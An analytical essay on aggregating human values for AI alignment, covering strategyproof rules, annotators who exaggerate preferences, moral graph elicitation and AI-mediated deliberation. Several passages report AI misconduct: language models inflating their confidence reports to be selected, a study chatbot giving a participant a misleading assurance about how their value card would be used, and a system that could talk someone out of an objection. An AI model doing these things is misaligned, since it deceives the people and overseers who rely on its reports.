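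A single annotator can do far more damage in the worst case. Suppose their favourite answer contains a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care about that feature as much as all the others together care about theirs, they can make the system give an answer that is almost worthless to everyone else. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would prevent this attack when there are many other annotators, but not the one in the table, where B would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

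### What a full guarantee costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if *k* annotators can have any preferences, a strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average utility, however much data it has.

Suppose ten people choose a style for a shared assistant. Each has a favourite style that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten like one other style nearly as much as their favourite. That shared second choice has a total utility of nearly 10, while each favourite has about 1. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance. These imply that when people can rank three or more options in any order, a strategyproof rule must let one person decide, consider only two fixed options, or draw lots between rules of these kinds. Letting one person decide never produces the shared second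 choice, and with enough possible styles, a rule limited to two of them will usually leave it out.

The median escapes this result because it assumes that everyone prefers settings closer to their own, which rules out most rankings. Kleine Buening and colleagues make a similar restriction by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method then combines estimation and aggregation:

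1. It estimates each annotator's weights from their comparisons.
2. It builds a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that fit that annotator's comparisons reasonably well.
3. It considers every way of picking one set of weights per annotator from these confidence sets, and takes the median on each feature.
4. It scores each policy by its worst result under any of these medians and chooses the policy with the highest score.

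If annotators could report their weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof. With estimated weights it is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimate can have the wrong sign. An annotator who slightly prefers detail might choose the more detailed answer 52.5 per cent of the time. After 25 comparisons, there is about a 40 per cent chance that most of their choices favour the less detailed answer. They can prevent this by always choosing the more detailed answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration does not weaken their guarantee for the group, because it makes the system more likely to estimate the sign correctly.

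With *n* comparisons per annotator and *d* features, their bounds are roughly

$$\text{gain from lying}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac dn},\qquad \text{loss in average utility}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac dk}+k\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

if we leave out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. The term $\sqrt{d/k}$ is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and $k\sqrt{d/n}$ is the loss from estimation error. Adding annotators reduces one but increases the other. The two are equal when *n* is about $k^3$, which for 100 annotators means a million comparisons each. These are upper limits, so the method may need far less data in practice.

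The bound also assumes that the median approaches the average as more people take part, but this may not happen when opinions are skewed. In the earlier case where 70 per cent of users slightly preferred X and 30 per cent strongly preferred Y, the median favours X however many people take part, even though Y has the higher average utility.

### Studying aggregation separately

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set estimation aside and ask which rules are strategyproof when people report their preferences directly. One is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what that person wants. It is strategyproof only if the designers set each person's chance of being picked before seeing the reports. A single model can have the same average effect by giving each answer with the right probability.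 Another strategyproof family of rules decides each choice between two answers by a vote in which extra support for an answer never counts against it.

Its loss of utility has no upper limit in theory, because it can follow a majority's mild preferences even when this leaves a few people much worse off. The loss was limited in data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and self-driving car dilemmas. In the kidney and food data, people differed mainly in how strongly they held their preferences rather than in what they preferred.

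Wojtowicz and colleagues say their work and that of Kleine Buening and colleagues address different layers of the problem. But if a system estimates people's preferences before applying random dictatorship, someone with a weak preference can exaggerate it to keep the estimate from having the wrong sign. The median has the same difficulty.

They also find that a pooled reward model can be strategyproof in one special case. If the system faces the same choices as the annotators did and answers with the probabilities in the fitted model, it has the same average effect as following a randomly chosen annotator each time. Annotators who always choose the answer they prefer then gain nothing by lying, but someone who chooses it only 73 per cent of the time would do better to choose it every time.

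The result changes if developers then train the system to always give the answer with the highest reward. In the earlier group of 100 people, B won the Borda count by 145 points to 110, although 55 people preferred A. If 36 of those 55 falsely rank B last, B drops to 109 points and A wins. So whether the same fitted model is open to manipulation depends on the training that follows.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes full strategyproofness as typically too restrictive and instead only limits how much anyone can gain by lying. Designers who take this approach still have to decide how large a gain is acceptable and check it against the final decision.

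### One false report under an egalitarian rule

A single false report can significantly change the egalitarian consensus, as Liscio and colleagues note, because one person at either end can move the midpoint. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose weights on safety are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, the consensus is 0.5 and leads to the strict speed limit. If Ben reports 0 instead of 0.2, the consensus falls to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.444, and the loose limit wins. Ben's lie would change the consensus just as much if a thousand more residents reported weights between 0.2 and 0.8, but it would then move the average by only about 0.0002.

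Ana can respond by reporting 1, which brings the consensus back to 0.5. Once people at both ends report the most extreme values allowed, the consensus is the midpoint of the scale, whatever anyone really wants.

Lowering a person's weight does not help against false reports under an egalitarian consensus, because the weights cancel out. If Solidago used this rule, an account with a voting right of 0.003 would have as much power as a trusted one. A security team and an aggregation team that worked separately could easily miss this.

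People can still gain by pretending to be badly off when the egalitarian rule is applied to utilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for max-min training. Suppose the second annotator in their example cares equally about detail and warmth, and so values A at 0.5 and B at 0.375. The system chooses A if both annotators are honest. If the first annotator again pretends to dislike warmth, A appears to be worth nothing to them, so the system chooses B, which appears better for them.

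Discarding extreme reports would stop such lies but could also exclude the people the rule is meant to protect. Farhadkhani and colleagues warn that erasing outliers can silence minorities. Designers could instead check the reports that determine the result, which are often few. Alternatively, they could protect the typical member of each group, so that many people would have to lie to change the result, but this requires a reliable way to establish who belongs to which group.

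### Testing the whole process

Liscio and colleagues call for measuring resilience to false reports both for each process and for the whole framework. One measure is the most that anyone can gain by lying:

$$G=\max_i\,\max_{D_i'}\Big[u_i\big(F(E(D_i',D_{-i}))\big)-u_i\big(F(E(D_i,D_{-i}))\big)\Big]$$

Here *E* is the estimation step, *F* is the aggregation rule, $D_i$ contains person *i*'s honest answers, $D_i'$ false ones, and $D_{-i}$ everyone else's answers. For the three people choosing a filter setting, *G* is 0 if the median uses their reports directly. With the shrinkage step, *G* is 0.57, because the third person can reduce their distance to the result from 0.57 to 0 by answering falsely.

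Testing the parts separately can also make a process look worse than it is. If the system estimates each person's setting only from their own report, a report of 100 produces an absurd estimate for that person, but the median stays at 0.4. Separate tests are still useful for finding the source of a problem. A test of the whole process should also include groups who coordinate false reports, because no single supporter of A could have changed the Borda result.

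### Payments and later checks

Designers could also make lying expensive. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, each person pays for the loss their report causes others. In the example with detail and warmth, the first annotator's lie causes the second a loss of 0.5, so the first would have to pay 0.5 to gain 0.25. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work that applies such payments to language model training, and Park and colleagues also propose a payment scheme.

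These payments require the common unit that comparisons don't provide. A charge of 10 euros also deters a poor annotator more than a rich one. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and Farhadkhani and colleagues add that there may be ethical reasons against them.

Other schemes pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's, which can reward honesty when there is no correct answer to check against. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that one such method, peer prediction, rewards honesty if participants all start with the same beliefs about how likely different answers are. This condition is hard to meet when people have different values, because they may also have very different ideas of what their neighbours think.

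Payments based on a reference answer can also fail if a report can influence that answer. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) gives an example with the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by its squared error. An honest forecast of an event with a 50 per cent chance has an expected penalty of 0.25. But if a forecast of 70 per cent raises the recorded chance to 70 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 0.21. A value learning system that scored people against a consensus built partly from their own answers would have the same weakness.

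A later step can also reward the false reports that a payment is meant to discourage. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested this with language models that reported how confident they were in an answer. When the system selected the models that reported the highest confidence, the models raised their reported confidence by 0.218 on average, and 95.8 per cent of those that could pass the cutoff for selection by exaggerating did so. Adding a payment based on the Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still passed the cutoff. People may respond differently, but they too would have a reason to exaggerate if the decision mattered more to them than the payment.

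When reports can later be checked against the facts, a system can reward honesty with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study drivers who report on traffic and want more influence over future results. After each round, the platform checks the reports against delayed data from road sensors and gives more weight to accurate drivers. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is then the best strategy and that the total extra error grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. A plain median does worse in this setting because it never gives full weight to the most accurate driver. The method depends on facts that can be checked later, such as traffic, so it can't verify a report of how much Ana cares about safety.

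## Participation, legitimacy and the right to object

People can also check a system's estimate of their values and object to it. Liscio and colleagues use such objections in a feedback loop. In their example, policy makers drafting COVID-19 rules consult citizens, healthcare providers, transit authorities and small businesses on an online platform. The participants discuss and vote on proposals, and the system uses this behaviour to estimate each person's value system and the group's. The estimate for a participant called Amber differs noticeably from the group's, so an AI agent that represents her looks for the reason.

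| Possible reason | Step to revise | Example of a revision |
|---|---|---|
| The list of values leaves out something Amber cares about | Identification | Add the missing value |
| The system misread what Amber did or wrote | Estimation | Adapt the language model to a minority language |
| Amber disputes that her values differ from the group's | Aggregation | Move from a utilitarian to an egalitarian setting |

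The agent can ask Amber why she voted for a proposal, or show her which values the system found in her arguments. She and the agent can then discuss this with other participants. Liscio and colleagues do not want the revisions to be fully automatic.

Amber may also disagree with most people. Liscio and colleagues accept that her value system can still differ from the group's after these steps. A real disagreement does not show that any step is faulty, so it should lead to a review of the aggregation rule only if Amber objects to how the rule treats people in her position, for example because it gives a minority no influence.

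The loop starts only when someone appears to differ from the group, so it misses people whom the system wrongly counts with the majority. Suppose 20 of 100 participants put safety first and 80 put freedom first, and the system misclassifies one in ten of each group. It then counts 26 people as putting safety first, 18 of them correctly. If agents question only those 26, they will find the 8 errors among them but miss the 2 people who put safety first and were counted with the majority. The minority then ends up with 18 members instead of 20. Also questioning a random sample of all participants could find such errors.

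### Inspecting the parts and the whole

Amber's complaint is easier to deal with when the system estimates people's weights and aggregates them in separate steps. Suppose it puts her weight on safety at 0.5 and she says it should be 0.8. Staff can change that number without changing anyone else's and see whether the decision changes. In a joint fit like the one for the Swiss travellers, her correction could also change other people's weights and groups.

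Separate steps also let designers assign responsibility. A statistician can answer for an error in estimating Amber's values but has no authority over how much she should count; an elected council might decide that. Each of Baum's three choices (standing, measurement and aggregation) could then have someone responsible for it. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, say that value inference needs channels for both consent and dissent to be legitimate. Someone may consent to having her values estimated but dissent from the rule that combines them, and she can say so only if she can tell the two steps apart.

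The argument for coupling the steps is that some errors appear only when they work together. Liscio and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a process works as intended, from validation, which checks whether it satisfies its users. In the Dutch energy consultation, a resident who inspected only her own table might have found nothing to object to, even though the utilitarian consensus was a table of zeros.

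These two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Amber's complaint concerns the whole process, because it compares her estimate with the group's result, but correcting the fault requires knowing which part caused it. Designing the parts jointly while keeping them as separate modules allows both the complaint and the correction, whereas fitting them jointly makes the correction harder.

### Three objections to coupling

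Joint design can make a person's estimated values depend on what other people said. When shrinkage lowered Ana's weight on safety from 0.8 to 0.65, she could fairly have objected that 0.65 describes her town better than it describes her. Separate design does not prevent this, since the Dutch researchers pooled everyone's motivations before estimating anyone's values. Using other people's data also improves the estimates for people who have answered few questions. The system could show Ana both numbers and let her choose between them or correct them.

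That reply doesn't work for people who never took part. According to Abia Alonso and colleagues, 137,622 people, about 6.5 per cent of residents, voted in the 2023 Paris participatory budget. The researchers cite a study that combined voters' choices with an estimate of society's values and found that the compromise satisfied both participants and non-participants. This may well be fairer to non-voters than ignoring them, but they have not seen the estimate used to represent them. The designers would at least have to publish it and give people an easy way to dispute it.

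A more serious worry is that the aim for the group may distort the estimate of what an individual wants. Suppose a joint fit chooses Amber's weight on safety, *x*, by minimising

$$(x-y)^2+\lambda\,(x-m)^2$$

where *y* is the average of her answers, *m* is the consensus and $\lambda$ measures how much the designers want agreement. The solution is $x=(y+\lambda m)/(1+\lambda)$. If her answers average 0.8, the consensus is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 1, the fit gives her a weight of 0.6. Unlike shrinkage, this pull would be just as strong after a thousand answers, because it reflects the designers' wish for agreement rather than any doubt about what Amber meant.

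Designers can avoid this and still design jointly if they keep the group's aim out of the formula that turns answers into estimates. The method that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied to the travellers does not fully do this, because it also adjusts the weights to keep the groups' value systems distinct. Designers could check the effect by estimating everyone's values again without the group term, finding the people whose estimates change most, and asking them which estimate is right.

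Joint design also needs an agreed aim for the group, and someone has to choose it. Liscio and colleagues point out that people might not agree on a single ethical principle for aggregation. Letting them vote on the rule only moves the problem, as in this invented vote by 100 residents:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Utilitarian | Majority vote | Egalitarian |
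| 35 | Egalitarian | Majority vote | Utilitarian |
| 25 | Majority vote | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |

The utilitarian rule wins if only first choices count, but the majority vote wins if the residents compare the rules two at a time, beating the utilitarian rule by 60 to 40 and the egalitarian rule by 65 to 35. Someone must therefore already have decided how to choose among the rules.

Separate design has the same problem, which may be harder to see there, for instance when a technician sets *p*. The choice also often makes no difference. Liscio and colleagues suggest computing the consensus under several ethical principles at once. If they all lead to the same speed limit, nobody has to choose between them, and if they don't, a council can decide and explain why. Coupling does add one danger, because designers who have seen the estimates can pick the rule that gives the result they want.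 A council could prevent this by settling the rule on simulated data first, but it would then lose one of the attractions of joint design, the ability to fit the rule to the real data.

### Moral graph elicitation

Some designs ask people for their values and combine them in a single process. In one such process, moral graph elicitation, participants judge which values are wiser than others. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested it on 500 Americans who were representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation:

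1. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons of the January 6 rioters.
2. A chatbot interviewed the participant about what they would pay attention to when answering, and summarised this on a "values card".
3. The software merged cards that seemed to express the same value.
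4. Participants read AI-written stories about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser.
5. Where most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web search.

PageRank counts votes indirectly as well as directly. If one person considers A wiser than B and another considers D wiser than A, the vote for A also helps D. In the abortion scenario, this moved the "Informed Autonomy" card towards the top as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. The card was the most common one among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the process finds expertise without deciding in advance who the experts are. But the result concerns one card in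 one scenario, and it depends on the aggregation rule.

The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value had ended up in a fair position. For the second question, they saw their own card, one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, rather than the whole graph. An appendix cites this result as showing that people endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim, because someone can think a vote was fair and still disagree with the outcome.

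Participants could edit their cards, and anyone can trace a winning value back to the conversations behind it. But if the software matched a new card to an earlier one, it showed the participant the earlier card instead and asked how well it fitted. Ninety-five per cent said the merged value represented them well. Participants also had no control over the stories, which the researchers designed to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people, and they could measure this by showing half the participants an equally convincing story about the opposite move.

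One published interview shows how an objection can be left unaddressed. A participant who opposed abortion on religious grounds received a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this only for Christians, because encouraging other religions would violate their own faith. The chatbot answered that the card would not guide interactions with all users, and asked the participant to judge it only for their own use of ChatGPT. The participant agreed, but again "only with fellow Christians", and the transcript ends without a revised card.

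The assurance was misleading, because the graph is meant to combine people's values into a target for training a model that serves many users. In Amber's terms, the participant's objection was about aggregation, but the chatbot treated it as a question about the estimate. The final graph also represents few such conflicts, because Klingefjord and colleagues left out the value conflicts they could not resolve, about 4 per cent of cases, and ignored the arrows in one small circle.

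### Generative social choice

A group can publish several positions instead of forcing everyone into one. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write a short list of statements that represents a population's views proportionally. They use the model to predict how highly a person would rate a statement and to write statements that a given set of people would rate highly.

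With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, adds it to the list, sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats this with the rest. If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the list satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. This means that there is a way to assign equal numbers of people to the statements so that no group *S*, alternative statement *a* and rating level $\theta$ meet both of these conditions:

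$$|S|\ge\frac nk,\qquad u_i(a)\ \ge\ \theta\ >\ u_i(\omega(i))\quad\text{for everyone in } S$$

Here *n* is the number of people, *k* the number of statements and $\omega(i)$ the statement assigned to person *i*. In other words, if the assigned statements all fall below some level for a group of 20 people, no other single statement could have reached that level for all 20.

Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy. A sample of 100 US residents explained their views in writing and rated five example statements. The language model's predictions of their ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers then showed the final five statements to 100 new people and assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers asked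 the language model directly for five representative statements, the figure was 78, so the formal process probably accounts for only a small part of the success.

The people whose answers went into the list never saw it, and the second sample could rate the statements but not change them. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose letting participants vote on the list and on one another's statements, and adopting the list only if none of the participants' statements reveals a violation. This sets a precise threshold for objections. Amber could not block the list alone, but she and 19 others could if they all rated her statement at a level that none of their assigned statements reached.

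The original guarantee fails if the model makes mistakes. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, prove a version that weakens gradually instead. As the predictions and generated statements get worse, the guarantee allows larger groups to be neglected, or their members' ratings to fall further short. Estimation and aggregation remain separate tasks, but designers can work out how errors in one affect the other. The new process also limits the total length of the list and divides the space in proportion to people's views. If nine people hold a view and one holds the opposite, the majority view gets nine tenths of the words.

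Boehmer and colleagues tested the method on existing drug reviews and contributions to an online deliberation, where it did better than four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality. The people who wrote those texts had no chance to object to the results.

Good average performance can hide a failure for one side. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* tested rules in which language models wrote common-ground statements about abortion, the electoral college and healthcare. For conservative voters, these rules consistently did worse than a voting rule that chose among existing statements, and sometimes worse than a random choice.

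Another design, in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), applies the group's rule to the choice of each token (a word or part of one), with the aim of being fair to the participants. The paper presents this as easier to verify than a judgment made after a model has written the statement. That may be true for an auditor with the software, but a participant is more likely to object to a sentence than to a token.

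### AI-mediated deliberation

Tessler and colleagues' "Habermas Machine" (2024) lets participants respond to the group's statement before it is final. They write their opinions, and a language model drafts several group statements. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a second model predicts how much people would endorse each draft. A voting rule combines rankings of the drafts, participants criticise the result, and the system revises it.

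*Habermolt* (2026) describes a large UK study in which Tessler and colleagues tested the system. Participants rated its statements above those of human mediators, and more than 56 per cent preferred them. The system also took dissenting opinions into account instead of just following the majority. The preference for its statements is clear but not overwhelming, and it doesn't show whether the system understood participants' values.

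Participants could see the group statement and influence it through their criticisms, a more direct way to object than the first 100 people in the abortion study had. But criticising a sentence does not correct a wrong prediction of what someone would endorse, and the same error could affect the next draft. The system also gives participants no information about the issue. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists this among its limits and recommends human oversight. On the platforms Polis and Remesh, by contrast, participants write the statements themselves and vote on one another's, so they can recognise their own words in the result. However, *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that each person votes on only a small fraction of the statements.

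*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of the conversation, which they need not deeply believe. A jointly endorsed statement is therefore not a consensus value system. Amber might accept "we all want safe schools" to keep the discussion going while still giving freedom more weight. The statement can also record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would often be more useful to a value learning system than a vaguer sentence that everyone can endorse.

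*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not make consensus the goal of deliberation. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the optimisation target, the training data and the aggregation method all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. These criticisms support keeping such choices visible to participants, who can't dispute an aim they don't know about.

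Reading and replying also take time, which limits how many people can take part. *Habermolt* proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. This would save effort but bring back the problem of estimation, because a representative that misunderstands Amber would also judge for her whether a statement is acceptable.

### Does deliberation reveal values or change them?

If Amber's weight on safety rises from 0.5 before a discussion to 0.7 afterwards, she may have discovered what she valued all along or changed her mind, and we can't tell which from the two numbers. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) say that reflection can revise a person's value preferences or make a hidden preference explicit.

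Liscio and colleagues argue that people are often unaware of their values until a concrete choice or someone with different values makes them think. Klingefjord and colleagues welcome changes in people's values, and object that averaging present values would cut off moral learning. In their study, 70.3 per cent of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But values can also change for worse reasons. Abia Alonso and colleagues warn of groupthink and polarisation, and note that deliberation can produce different results from the same starting point, whereas a formal aggregation rule always gives the same result for the same input.

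Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to different discussion groups. If discussion only revealed values that people already had, the groups should on average reach about the same results. Discussion would be changing people's values too if the results depended heavily on who was in the group. Even then, the change might not be bad, since Amber may recognise a value as her own only after a nurse has described it. A second interview some weeks later would help show whether she still held that value once the social pressure had gone.

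The distinction matters most when a system has an incentive to produce agreement. Ajmeri and colleagues want to align people's values and society's norms by revising the norms and influencing the values. They treat patterns of rule-breaking and protest as signs that a norm may need revision, but warn that an organisation whose members never reflect may have to keep adjusting its norms to passing demands. They want reflection to be open to audit and to preserve people's autonomy. Without such limits, a system could persuade Amber to drop her objection, and its measure of agreement would rise just as if it had corrected a mistake.

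Abia Alonso and colleagues mention the Delphi method, whose anonymous, repeated questionnaires reduce social pressure while still letting people respond to one another. Designers can also keep Amber's first answers alongside her later ones, record what she saw or read in between, and ask her which answers should count. If she says the discussion helped her understand herself, the system can use her later answers. If she says she gave in because everyone else had agreed, it should use her first answers and count her as dissenting.
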